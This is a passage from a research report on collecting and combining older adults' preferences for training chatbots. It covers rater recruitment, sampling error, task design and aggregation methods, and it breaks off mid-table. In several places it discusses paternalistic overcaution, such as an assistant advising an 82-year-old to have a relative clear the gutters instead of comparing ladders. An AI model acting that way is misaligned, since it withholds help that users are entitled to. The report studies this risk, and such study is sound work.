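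Healthy older people know more words than younger people but take longer to process them. García therefore suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that slower speech may suit them better than simpler words. He expects people with dementia to need both. But older adults may find it harder to work out a new word's meaning from context, according to *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025), so an answer about phone settings could briefly define "cache" without simplifying its other words.

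Older people also don't simply want shorter or longer answers. The talkative and reserved versions of Robin did about equally well overall, but the reserved version's results depended more on what it said. Willingness to adopt it was 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale when it cited something happening at that moment, such as a sensor showing that the bin was full, than when it cited an earlier conversation. For the talkative version, the difference was 0.02 points. The research on elderspeak found benefits in both shorter sentences and fuller explanations, and one answer can have both. A reward model that only rewards long answers, or only short ones, would not capture these preferences.

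None of these studies tested whether older people want instructions one step at a time, with a pause for confirmation. An invented example shows why this would be hard to learn from ordinary preference data.

Suppose a user asks how to recover deleted photographs, which takes eight steps. Answer A lists all eight, while Answer B gives the first and asks the user to say when it has worked. If each step has a 90% chance of going right without help, the chance of getting through all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the chatbot checks after every step, as in Answer B, and can fix four out of five problems, each step works 98% of the time and the chance of finishing is 0.98⁸, or 85%.

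A rater who judges only the first reply compares A's complete answer with the first eighth of B's. B's advantage appears over the next seven exchanges, which the rater never has. Even an older rater who would like using B at home might choose A because its first reply looks more helpful. Recruiting more older raters wouldn't solve this, and could make the reward model favor A more strongly.

Comparing whole conversations, as in HUMAINE, could capture some of the difference in pace, but an older person's preference for the more patient chatbot would be mixed up with their reactions to its other qualities. Written preference data doesn't include delays or speech rates. There is also no direct evidence here that current models have learned when to stop and wait. Users can ask for one step at a time, but those new to chatbots may not know that.

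### Advice, warnings and family involvement

An assistant can also do too much for someone. Studies of home assistants suggest that how much intervention older people accept depends on the risk and on the reason they are given for the intervention.

In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) showed 23 older adults storyboards in which an assistant gave routine reminders or emergency alerts and offered different explanations. The study used speed dating, a method in which participants see many short design ideas one after another and discuss each. How much participants valued an explanation depended on how risky the situation seemed. They also responded differently to explanations that referred to an earlier conversation than to those that referred to sensors in the home.

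The larger experiment with Robin found a similar pattern, with explanations based on sensors especially useful in emergencies. If a stove may be on, a current reading gives Arthur a better reason to get up than something he said last week. But across routine and emergency situations together, the advantage was small, from 0.10 points for trust to 0.25 for willingness to adopt the assistant.

Mathur said in a Georgia Tech news article (2026) that older people reacted badly to one kind of justification, the confidence score. When told that an assistant was 92% confident, they wanted to know what the figure was based on. Mathur said other research showed that younger people like numbers in explanations, but this comparison is between separate studies, which may also have covered different kinds of decisions.

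Some of the preference for the warm Robin may have been a preference for being left to decide. The warm version offered its reminder as something that might be helpful, while the blunt version gave Arthur an order. A neutral version that left the choice to Arthur might have done just as well. Mathur and colleagues did not compare the warm version with the reserved one, which also gave the facts without an order, because the two differed in more than one personality trait.

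The participants, Prolific workers in their sixties on average, were also judging on behalf of Arthur, a fictional man living alone. Someone could approve of a reminder for Arthur and still find it irritating in their own home. The researchers had chosen the reminders and alerts, so the ratings show which explanation people preferred once the assistant had interrupted, but not whether they would have wanted the interruption.

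Designers often add features that users haven't requested. According to Infobae, Ami Chat's conversations included questions about cognition, mental health and vitality, adapted from a World Health Organization guide. The questions followed a review of age-friendly design that recommended cognitive checks. They could catch a problem early, but someone who wanted a chat might feel examined. The reported results concern willingness to use the chatbot as a whole, so they don't show what people thought of the questions.

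Family members can also want different things. Some couples in the speed-dating study liked the idea that explanations could show them each other's daily routines. A husband might be reassured to learn that his wife had taken her tablets, but she might prefer to tell him herself, and an assistant that learns from his approval would not learn that.

Research on care homes and hospitals provides the clearest evidence that a well-meant tone can be unwelcome. Carers who use elderspeak usually want to comfort people or gain their cooperation, but many older people experience it as controlling. García describes a programme that trained nursing home staff to use neutral intonation, address residents directly and explain tasks instead. Afterwards, staff completed care with less disruption and relied less on antipsychotic medication. Residents' reactions revealed a problem that carers had missed when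 judging tone for themselves.

Raters can be in much the same position as those carers. Suppose a user writes, "I'm 82 and need to clear my gutters. Which ladder should I buy?" One answer compares ladders and mentions how to secure them. Another tells the user to ask a relative to do it. A rater of 25, perhaps thinking of a grandparent, might pick the second because it seems responsible. An 82-year-old might find it insulting, or might agree with it. The comparison can capture either view, since the difference between the answers is in the text, but it records only the view of whoever is rating. None of these studies tested whether raters' ages affect such choices.

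There is little evidence on how current models answer a question like this. The finding that GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model attribute fewer goals to older people makes excess caution plausible. Hong and Choi suggest that designers could use their method to look for paternalistic framing. But they studied descriptions of older people, so advice to an individual would need a separate test. That test would have to include cases where caution is right, because a model that never suggested help would also serve some older users badly.

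### What older people use chatbots for

Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2026 what they use chatbots for. The published percentages are lower for older adults for every purpose, but they count everyone of a given age, including people who never use a chatbot, and only 23% of those aged 65 or over use one. Dividing each figure by the share of that age group who use chatbots gives an estimate for users alone.

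| Purpose | All aged 18–29 | All aged 65+ | Users aged 18–29 | Users aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 54% | 20% | 82% | 87% |
| Medical advice | 27% | 11% | 41% | 48% |
| News | 15% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Diet and fitness information | 30% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Fun or entertainment | 33% | 7% | 50% | 30% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 34% | 5% | 52% | 22% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 2% | 30% | 9% |
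| Companionship | 7% | 1% | 11% | 4% |

Older users are at least as likely as younger ones to look for information or medical advice, and more likely to ask for news. They are much less likely to use chatbots for entertainment, images or emotional support. If a little over a fifth of the roughly 5,000 people surveyed were 65 or over, about 265 people in that age group used chatbots, which gives a margin of error of around six percentage points for their answers. Chance could therefore explain the difference for medical advice, but not the larger differences for images and emotional support.

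Only about 1% of Americans aged 65 or over use a chatbot for companionship, yet studies such as the one on Ami Chat focus on what would make a good companion. More older people might want a companion chatbot if it suited them, and Singapore may differ from the United States. Still, an American developer with money for a few hundred prompts from older people would probably learn more from prompts about health and everyday information than from ones about companionship.

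User feedback would cover some of older people's topics better than others. Someone aged 65 or over is 0.41 times as likely as someone under 30 to ask a chatbot for medical advice, but only a tenth as likely to ask for emotional support. So if a model handles an older widow's grief badly, very little feedback from people like her would reveal it. Older people would also give little feedback on work. Most people over 65 don't have a job, and among people who do, 18% of those 65 or over use chatbots for work, compared with 41% of those under 30.

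Knowing the broad purpose of a chat reveals little about the particular question, since "searching for information" could mean comparing pensions or finding a recipe. Surveys of current use also can't show what the many older people who don't use chatbots would ask, so a developer would have to get prompts from them directly.

### How older people phrase their questions

For *Helping the Helper* (2026), Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues had 27 older adults keep diaries of the help they needed with technology. Their requests were often wordy or incomplete, and contained too much detail or too little. The study had no younger comparison group, so it can't show that younger people ask more clearly.

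*How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* cites an experiment in which older adults used more pronouns than younger adults when telling a story from pictures. Older speakers may also more often leave it unclear what a pronoun refers to. *ElderBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate mobile phones, draws on earlier research to argue that older people rely more on context, fragments and vague references when they ask for technical help. Agents typically assume an explicit command.

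Language models can handle at least some of this. Sharifi and colleagues had a model rewrite older people's requests, and 48 younger adults who acted as helpers understood the rewritten versions better than the originals, at 93.7%. Another 34 older adults found 94.7% of the resulting solutions easy to act on. Rewriting could help users, but it could also spoil preference data. If a developer rewrote older people's prompts before raters saw them, the reward model would not learn to judge answers to the original wording.

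Suppose someone writes, "It's gone again. How do I get it back?" A good reply would probably ask what has gone. Now suppose every prompt in the training data was clear, and raters preferred a direct answer to a clarifying question 80% of the time. Those choices fit a scoring rule that always penalizes clarifying questions, but they fit equally well with one that penalizes them after clear prompts and rewards them when the prompt leaves out something essential.

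The two rules differ only on prompts that aren't in the data, so they fit the recorded choices equally well. If the reward model learns the first rule, it will score the clarifying question 1.39 (the logarithm of 80/20) lower than the direct answer and predict that only 20% of people would prefer the question, when the real figure for this prompt might be 80%. The reward model may well predict better than that, because it starts from a language model trained on a great many conversations.

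## Recruiting older raters and designing the rating task

A developer that wants older adults' preferences in its data first has to decide how many older raters to recruit. The number depends on how precisely it wants to measure their preferences.

### Setting targets

Suppose 60% of older adults prefer one answer to another, and a developer estimates this from a random sample of n older raters who each judge the pair once. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is:

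1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

If 5% of a pool of 1,500 raters are older adults, there are 75 of them, and the margin of error for their preferences is about 11 percentage points. If 60% of them prefer one answer, the true share among older people could be anywhere from 49% to 71%, so the developer couldn't be sure which answer most older people prefer. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 370 older raters.

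A quota matching the American adult population (23% aged 65 or over) would almost achieve this, with 345 older raters, but only for the 65+ group as a whole. The table shows the margins for separate age bands, assuming that four in ten older adults are 75 or over.

| Plan for 1,500 raters | Under 65 | 65–74 | 75 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% older adults | 1,425 (±2.5 points) | 45 (±14) | 30 (±18) |
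| Proportional quota | 1,155 (±2.8) | 207 (±6.7) | 138 (±8.2) |
| Deliberate oversampling | 760 (±3.5) | 370 (±5.0) | 370 (±5.0) |

Oversampling older adults raises the margin of error for younger people by less than a point. But it makes older adults about half of the pool, roughly twice their share of the population, so the developer has to weight their ratings down before combining them with everyone else's.

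Raters usually judge many comparisons, which helps when the question is about a general pattern, such as whether older people tend to prefer longer answers. One person's judgements resemble each other, though, so they add less information than judgements by different people. If n people make m judgements each, and r is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the data are worth this many independent judgements:

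n × m / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With an r of 0.1, 75 people who make 40 judgements each give as much information as about 610 independent judgements, for a margin of just under four points. Asking each person for more judgements can never raise that total above 75/0.1, or 750. Extra judgements don't help with any single pair of answers, and they can't make up for 75 people who are unusual for their age.

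### Finding older people online

Researchers recruit online mainly through crowdsourcing sites and panel services. On crowdsourcing sites, such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, people choose paid tasks from a list. Panel services invite people who have already joined a survey panel. In 2021, Cohen, Lempert and colleagues gave Americans the same set of tests through three services of each kind (*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, 2026).

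| Service | Kind | Final sample | Aged 70–79 | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Crowdsourcing | 175 | 10 | 0 |
| CloudResearch MTurk Toolkit | Crowdsourcing | 196 | 24 | 2 |
| Prolific | Crowdsourcing | 202 | 18 | 1 |
| Lucid | Panel | 456 | 113 | 28 |
| Prime Panels | Panel | 211 | 33 | 35 |
| Qualtrics Panels | Panel | 518 | 172 | 31 |

These numbers partly reflect what the researchers asked for. The oldest band they could request on Mechanical Turk was 55 and over, and they asked Prolific for only ten people aged 75 or over. But CloudResearch, which screens Mechanical Turk workers for quality, failed to fill a quota of 40 people aged 71 or over, so the researchers lowered the minimum age to 65 for the last 15 places. Lucid and Qualtrics each supplied far more people in their seventies than the 30 requested, at no extra charge.

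*Online panels in social science research* (2019) puts the share of Mechanical Turk workers over 60 at 3.3%, so a developer looking for 370 people aged 75 or over would probably do better with a panel service. But panel services often limit studies to about 20 minutes and set participants' pay themselves.

Crowdsourcing can be quick for a smaller study. Turner, Engelsma and colleagues (2020), in *Recruiting older adult participants through crowdsourcing platforms*, recruited 97 people aged 65 and over through Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They found both sites fast and cheap, and Prolific more efficient. Low pay can slow recruitment, however. Ogletree and Katz (2021), in *How Do Older Adults Recruited Using MTurk Differ From Those in a National Probability Sample?*, varied what they paid and found that recruitment took between 138 and 485 hours longer at the lowest rate.

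### Coverage error

A large sample of older adults can still give the wrong answer if it comes from a source that leaves out part of the population. This is coverage error, and its size is:

share left out × (result among people covered − result among people left out)

Suppose half of older adults would never join an online panel. Among those who would, 50% prefer step-by-step instructions, compared with 70% of the rest. The true figure for all older adults is 60%, but the panel gives 50%, an error of 0.5 × (50 − 70), or −10 points. Recruiting ten thousand panel members would make the margin of error tiny but would not correct this 10-point error.

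Older people on crowdsourcing sites seem to be unusual for their age. Turner and colleagues concluded that the pool was limited to generally healthy, well-educated people who use technology actively. Ogletree and Katz compared older Mechanical Turk workers with participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey based on a random sample. They found substantial differences, the largest in verbal fluency and reasoning by analogy, and the Mechanical Turk workers did better on both.

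Cohen and colleagues found a similar gap between the two kinds of online service. After adjusting for education, they estimated that a 48-year-old panel member scored 11 percentage points lower on a vocabulary test than someone of the same age from a crowdsourcing site. Panel members also completed about seven fewer items on a timed test of matching symbols to digits, roughly the difference that 15 years of ageing made across the whole sample. The gap didn't vary significantly with age, so it probably applies to older participants too.

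This doesn't show that panel members are typical of older adults. Some may have tried less hard, since Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qualtrics participants failed more attention checks than Prolific participants. The study also required a desktop or laptop computer, which excluded anyone who goes online only by phone or tablet.

Personality could affect chatbot preferences more directly than vocabulary does. Panel members scored lower on openness, a trait that includes curiosity about new things. The gap was about 0.2 points on a five-point scale at age 48, and the researchers' estimates imply it doubles by 75. A developer that recruited 75-year-olds only from crowdsourcing sites might wrongly conclude that people that age enjoy an experimental, chatty assistant, because its raters would be more adventurous than most people their age.

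### Reaching people who don't join survey sites

Probability-based panels avoid part of this problem because they invite a random sample of households instead of waiting for volunteers. One of them, Foresight 50+, is a joint project of AARP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC's *Foresight 50+ Demographics Report* (2024) records 31,130 active members aged 50 or over in December 2023, so 740 older raters would be about 2.4% of the membership. These panels usually cost much more than open ones, and people can still decline to join. Foresight 50+ represents people who live in households, so it leaves out nursing home residents.

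Libraries, senior centres and older people's organisations can reach people who would never look for paid tasks online. Staff can lend a tablet and stay nearby to help. The Ami Chat researchers recruited through such centres in Singapore. *AFFORCE* (Skorupska, Nielek and Kopeć, 2022), a set of design proposals for people aged 65 and over, suggests advertising on websites that older people already visit. It also suggests letting early participants recruit others, because older people often teach each other to use technology.

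People who attend the same centre tend to be alike, so the formula for repeated judgements applies here too, with centres in place of raters. If the correlation between members of a centre is 0.05, recruiting 37 people from each of ten centres gives the equivalent of about 130 independent raters and a margin of error of over eight points. Recruiting ten people from each of 37 centres is more work, but it gives the equivalent of about 255 independent raters and a margin of six points.

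Senior centres also have a coverage error, since they attract people who are mobile and sociable. Someone who rarely leaves the house might take part by telephone or through a home-care service. No channel reaches everyone, so a developer should use several and record which one each rater came through. Coverage error is less of a worry if library users and panel members of the same age choose the same answers, but if they disagree, the panel's figure can't represent the whole age group.

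### Pay, consent and cognitive impairment

Petrova and colleagues paid HUMAINE participants £9 an hour, or £2.25 for a typical 15-minute session. At that rate, one session each for 740 older raters would cost about £1,700 in pay, before platform fees and the much larger cost of sending staff to libraries. With a fixed fee, someone who needs 25 minutes for the same task would earn £5.40 an hour, so it is fairer to pay raters for the time they take.

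Skorupska, Nielek and Kopeć argue that small payments do little to motivate older people, who respond more to learning something or helping a particular group. This seems to conflict with Ogletree and Katz's finding that low pay slowed recruitment. But Mechanical Turk workers have already chosen to look for paid tasks, and Turner and colleagues' participants named both payment and interest in the topic as reasons for taking part. Library users may care more about the purpose. Telling them afterwards what the developer learned from their ratings would take little effort, and Skorupska and colleagues consider such follow-up especially important for older people.

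A tick box isn't enough for consent when people choose their own topics, because an older rater may well type in details of an illness or a bank account. Before starting, raters should know that a company will use their choices to train a product, and who can read their conversations. They should also know that they can ask for their data to be deleted, but that it may be impossible to remove its influence from a model already trained on it. A developer can check that raters understand by asking them to explain the arrangement in their own words. Staff at a senior centre or care home should tell people that refusing won't affect their services.

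People with cognitive impairment also use AI assistants or might benefit from them, and a diagnosis doesn't by itself mean that someone can't consent. The ability to decide depends on the decision and can vary with the time of day. Many people with mild impairment could consent to a short session after a plain explanation. Where someone can't consent, the law in most places requires a representative's permission and an ethics review, and the session should still end if the person is reluctant.

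A relative or carer who sits in can read answers aloud without choosing between them. If the helper chooses, the developer should record the rating as the helper's. Ratings from people with dementia may need separate analysis, because a general sample of 370 people could include too few of them to show what they prefer.

### Designing the task

Skorupska, Nielek and Kopeć list small type, cryptic icons and complicated procedures, all found on many crowdsourcing sites, among the barriers for older people. They recommend sessions of 15 to 30 minutes, the option to take a long pause and see the context again on returning, and a practice mode in which nothing can go wrong. These proposals draw on earlier research and their own design work, so they are sensible starting points, but the effect of each one still needs testing. In *Older Adults' Motivation and Engagement with Diverse Crowdsourcing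 Citizen Science Tasks*, Skorupska, Jaskulska and colleagues (2022) had 33 older adults try several kinds of small task at home and rate each one after finishing it. A developer could test two or three versions of its rating screen in the same way.

The evidence for giving raters practice is better. Bui, Myerson and Hale, in *Age-Related Slowing in Online Samples*, found that older Mechanical Turk workers' response times improved more with practice than younger workers' did, though the older workers remained slower. A few unrecorded comparisons at the start would keep raters' initial difficulties with the buttons out of the data. These practice examples should teach raters how to use the screen without suggesting which kind of answer is right. If every example favours the shorter answer, for instance, raters will learn the developer's preference for short answers.

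Larger type and voice input are easy to offer. Text-to-speech can change how an answer's tone comes across, so the developer should record whether each rater read or listened.

HUMAINE lets raters chat for several turns on a topic they choose, which would suit older raters, but it tests pace poorly because it sends each message to both chatbots at once. In the earlier example about deleted photographs, "Done, what next?" makes sense only as a reply to the chatbot that gives one step at a time. Petrova and colleagues chose this arrangement because separate conversations could diverge too much to compare, but that divergence is part of what raters need to experience to judge pace. Raters could instead do the same task with each chatbot separately, in random order, and then choose between them. This would take about half an hour, which is too long for many panel services but within the range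 that Skorupska, Nielek and Kopeć recommend.

If raters write their own prompts, the developer should add a few pairs of answers that everyone judges, so that it can still compare age groups on the same material.

The wording of the question matters as well. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people judged how harmful images were to themselves and to others. The two judgements differed, and the gap varied between demographic groups. Raters, even 80-year-olds, may therefore respond differently to "Which answer would you rather have received?" and "Which answer is better for an older person?" The first question is better for finding out what older raters want.

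Asking only which answer is more helpful also leaves the rater to decide what "helpful" means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference. After the overall choice, a developer could ask:

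- Which answer had the tone you preferred?
- Which went at a better pace for you?
- Which treated you with more respect?
- What was the main reason for your choice?

Raters should be able to answer the last question aloud, because typing an explanation is slow for some people. Interviews with ten or twenty raters would show whether people of different ages understand "respect" in the same way.

Older HUMAINE participants called more ties, but nobody recorded why. Replacing a single tie button with separate buttons for "both suit me", "neither suits me" and "I can't tell" would show which kind of tie a rater means. If many older raters choose "neither suits me", the developer needs to give them different answers to compare. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option, because a forced choice may not reflect any preference.

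### Time limits and attention checks

Developers remove careless raters because random answers weaken the data. Some common filters would also remove careful older people.

Very short completion times are reasonable grounds for suspicion at any age. Upper limits are more of a problem. Suppose the typical younger rater takes 10 minutes and the typical older one takes 13, with the same relative spread (a standard deviation of 0.4 in the logarithms of the times). A 20-minute limit would then exclude about 4% of the younger raters and 14% of the older ones. The developer could drop the limit or let raters pause the clock.

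Slowness is a poor sign of inattention. Cohen and colleagues gave participants a test of sustained attention and found no overall change in accuracy with age, although older people responded more cautiously. On Mechanical Turk, older participants were more accurate than younger ones. But all of these people had already passed attention checks, and the researchers kept no data on those who failed, so it's unclear whether the checks excluded more older people. One check was a Captcha, which can be hard to read for someone with poor eyesight.

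Dropping all quality checks would be a mistake. *Comparing Data Collected on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to National Surveys* (2022) describes health surveys with more than 12,000 participants in total, in which quality checks generally made the samples more representative of American adults. A fair check tests attention without testing eyesight, speed or familiarity with websites. One example is asking raters which of two answers mentioned a doctor while both answers stay on the screen.

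Researchers recruiting older raters also have to verify their ages. Cohen and colleagues asked for age and year of birth at different points and excluded 56 people whose answers didn't match. They also found that scores on the symbol-matching test fell less steeply with age on Mechanical Turk than on the other two crowdsourcing services. Some Mechanical Turk workers may have overstated their age, though unusually capable older workers or careless younger ones would produce the same pattern.

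Automatic monitoring may also wrongly flag older raters. In HUMAINE, a language model checked the conversations for signs of low effort, such as single-word messages and sudden changes of topic. Participants got constructive warnings and were removed after the third. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample, so it can't have changed the overall results much. But older people's requests for help with technology are often incomplete, and a message like "gone again" may be sincere. A developer should count warnings and removals by age band before relying on such a monitor.

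### Filtering for consistency

Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority can remove most of a pool's older raters, and majority votes can hide a group's view. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups judged some content unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. An alternative is to remove raters whose own ratings are inconsistent with each other.

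Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much such a filter could change the results. They used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores to get an inconsistency ratio. A ratio well below 1 means the person scored prompts on the same theme similarly.

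The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that removing inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11 (7%). These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to combine the results of two opposite filters. Some verdicts near an even split might also have changed if the researchers had dropped half the raters at random.

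Used as a quality filter, the inconsistency ratio could also remove some of the most careful raters, because the prompts in PluriHarms range from benign to plainly harmful even within a theme. A rater who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 is telling them apart, but gets a higher ratio than a rater who scores both 90.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't break the changed verdicts down by age, but they did test whether age predicted the inconsistency ratio. They estimated an effect of 0.000 per year, with a standard error of 0.001. That is consistent with a difference of up to about 0.1 in either direction between raters 50 years apart in age, when a typical ratio was a little below 1. The filter therefore probably didn't remove many more older raters than younger ones. But the analysis covered only 97 people, all from Prolific, and tested for a steady change with age, so it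 provides little evidence about people over 75.

Repeating the same item is a more direct check. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and using 15 to 20 repeats to judge one rater reliably. By their figures, this adds about $250 to a $5,000 project.

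That schedule implies roughly 190 to 400 items per rater, which suits a professional workforce better than retired people doing half-hour sessions. A developer could instead give each older rater two repeats. Two are too few to judge anyone individually, but 370 people would produce 740, enough to show whether the age group as a whole gives stable answers. If it does, low agreement with younger raters is more likely to reflect a real difference in preference.

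### Asking a language model to play an older person

A developer could try to avoid recruiting older raters by telling a language model, "You are a 78-year-old widow. Which answer do you prefer?" Researchers already use such instructions, called persona prompts, to simulate survey respondents. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes claims that simulated respondents can replace much of the human sample in social science.

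The evidence on rating tasks is less encouraging. Orlikowski and colleagues got poor predictions from demographic details alone, and *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls the technique "not yet an effective approach" for simulating subjective judgements. This evidence is indirect, since neither result is specifically about people over 65 comparing chatbots' answers.

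*Elder-Sim* (2026) describes a platform that simulates older people as "digital twins" with stable personalities. A stable personality keeps a simulated person from changing character during a session, but it doesn't ensure that her choices match those of real people her age. The personality could consistently reflect stereotypes like those Hong and Choi found. For example, a simulated 82-year-old might accept advice to let a relative climb the ladder when a real one would resent it.

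Simulated raters may also agree with one another more than real older adults do. Suppose 60% of real older adults prefer the longer of two answers, but 95% of the simulated ones do. The majority choice is the same in both groups, and it matches 60% of real older adults, the most that any single choice could match. But a reward model trained on the simulated choices would learn a score gap of 2.9 between the two answers instead of 0.4.

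A developer could test simulated older raters by having them and real older raters judge the same few hundred pairs of answers, then comparing the percentage of each group that prefers each answer. It should try several versions of the simulation's instruction, in case the result depends on the wording. The simulation should also predict older people's choices better than assuming they choose whatever younger raters chose, since otherwise it adds nothing to the data the developer already has.

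Even a simulation that passed a test against real older raters would need to be tested against them again for new topics and new kinds of answer. A safer use for simulated raters is to try out the task before real raters start, for example to find pairs of answers too similar to be worth showing.

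## Combining ratings across ages and checking the result

Once raters of different ages have judged the same answers, a developer has to decide how much each group's choices should count. The simplest approach is to give older raters' choices more weight, so that they match older adults' share of the population. A developer can also protect whichever group is worst off, aim for a proportional mix of answers, or adapt the answers to each user.

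In the earlier invented example, 70% of younger raters and 20% of older raters prefer a brisk answer (A) to a step-by-step one (B). Depending on the method used to combine them, these ratings can produce a model that always writes A or one that never does.

### Weighting to the population

Post-stratification reweights results after collection so that each group counts according to its share of the population. Petrova and colleagues used it for HUMAINE's chatbot rankings. They combined each chatbot's shared score with its adjustments for age, ethnic and political groups as follows:

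population score = shared score + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

Each average weights the groups by their census shares. The factor of 1/√3 keeps the three sets of adjustments, when combined, on the same scale as a single set.

Suppose a chatbot's age adjustments are +0.3 for people aged 18–34, zero for those aged 35–54 and −0.3 for those aged 55 or over, and that these groups make up 30%, 33% and 37% of adults. The average age adjustment is 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.37, or −0.021. Older people's dislike of the chatbot almost disappears from the population score because younger people's liking for it nearly cancels it out. A developer interested in older users should also look at the score for people aged 55 or over.

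The formula uses census shares instead of the sample's, so a group with few raters still counts in full. But its adjustment is harder to estimate, and HUMAINE's statistical model pulls uncertain adjustments towards zero to avoid mistaking chance for a real difference. In a simplified version, the fraction of an observed difference that survives is:

spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The spread is how much groups typically differ. If it is 0.3 and 75 older raters each compare A with B once, the standard error is about 0.29 and roughly half of the difference remains in the model's estimate. With 370 older raters, 84% remains. Weighting the estimates afterward can't restore the part that the model removed.

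To use weights in training instead of ranking, a developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the reward model's error by the rater's weight. Suppose 75 of 1,500 raters (5%) are older adults and the developer wants them to count for 25%. Each older rater gets a weight of 0.25/0.05, or 5, and each younger rater gets 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. Unequal weights make the results less precise, and the effective sample size measures by how much:

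(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,500² / (75 × 5² + 1,425 × 0.79²) ≈ 814

The weighted pool is about as precise as 814 equally weighted raters. The older group's view still comes from 75 people, each with more than six times the influence of a younger rater, so eight careless older raters would do as much damage as about 50 careless younger ones.

Oversampling older raters and weighting them down works better. If 740 of the 1,500 raters are older adults and the developer weights them to 23%, the effective sample size is about 1,170, and the older group's results are based on 740 people.

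Weighting takes almost no extra work and needs no new training method. But it can't represent kinds of older people the developer never recruited, and in the example A still wins unless older raters count for more than 40%. A developer could choose a weight that high but would have to defend it on grounds of fairness, since the census wouldn't support it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule from social choice theory that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. The method first fits a separate reward model for each group. If nobody has recorded the groups, an algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. A developer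 that knows its raters' ages could instead fit one reward model per age band.

The second stage tunes the language model. At each step, the algorithm averages the scores that each group's reward model gives the language model's answers, then adjusts the language model to raise the lowest group average.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, using GPT-4 to simulate raters with different tastes. When the majority had ten times as many raters as the minority, a single reward model matched 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing. In three tests, models tuned on this kind of unbalanced data beat the untuned model only about 45% of the time by the minority's standards. The new method raised that rate to between 56% and 60%, and the majority's results also improved slightly.

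These results are encouraging, but GPT-4 was also the judge, and the tests used only 50 prompts. The groups' wishes may also have been fairly easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, so a short, positive review could satisfy both. An answer about a painful knee can't be both brisk and step by step, though a brisk answer that offers to go through the steps might satisfy many people in both groups.

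When two groups have opposite preferences, the result depends on where zero is set on each group's scale. Younger raters' choices put A 0.85 above B, while older raters' choices put A 1.39 below B. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would leave its gap between A and B unchanged, but would make that group look better off because the method compares scores across groups.

The table shows what the rule does in the example, leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

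| What scores zero for each group | How often the model writes A |
|---|---|
| Answer B | Never |
| Answer A | Always |
| The midpoint between A and B | 50% |
| The group's own favourite | 38% |
| The starting model's mix of answers | As often as before |

With B at zero, younger people can only gain from A and older people can only lose, so the rule protects older people by ruling out A. With A at zero, the positions are reversed. The last row gives either group a veto over any change, though it may look like the fairest starting point. A starting model that a young workforce has already made brisk will therefore stay brisk.

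A developer therefore has to choose a zero point and justify it. Otherwise, accidents of training could determine which group the rule protects. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, also notes that in practice, balancing competing goals can make training unstable and fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to direct tuning. Its algorithm tracks how badly the language model predicts each group's choices and gives more weight to groups with larger accumulated errors. These errors depend only on gaps between scores, so the choice of zero no longer matters. If one model had to answer everyone in the same way, this method would end up giving A and B equal scores, the same result as if older raters made 40% of the comparisons.

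Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn to write A for younger people and B for older ones. In tests on global opinion data, the method improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the gaps between groups. The researchers acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance.

However, large prediction errors aren't always a sign that a group has been neglected. Younger raters in the example split 70–30 and older raters 80–20. A model that predicted those percentages exactly would still have an average error of 0.61 for younger raters and 0.50 for older ones. The algorithm would therefore count younger people as worse off, although no model could predict their choices better.

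### Giving each view its share

Another aim is for the model to give each answer in proportion to the share of people who like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* without knowing which group anyone belongs to. People whose favourite answer is A will choose A in every comparison that includes it, so their share can't be larger than A's lowest win rate against any other answer. The method calculates this upper limit for every answer and has the model give answers in proportion to the limits.

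The earlier three-answer example, with 35% older raters, shows how this works. Answer C was a full page of background on the knee.

| Answer | Lowest win rate | How often the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52.5% (against B) | 44% |
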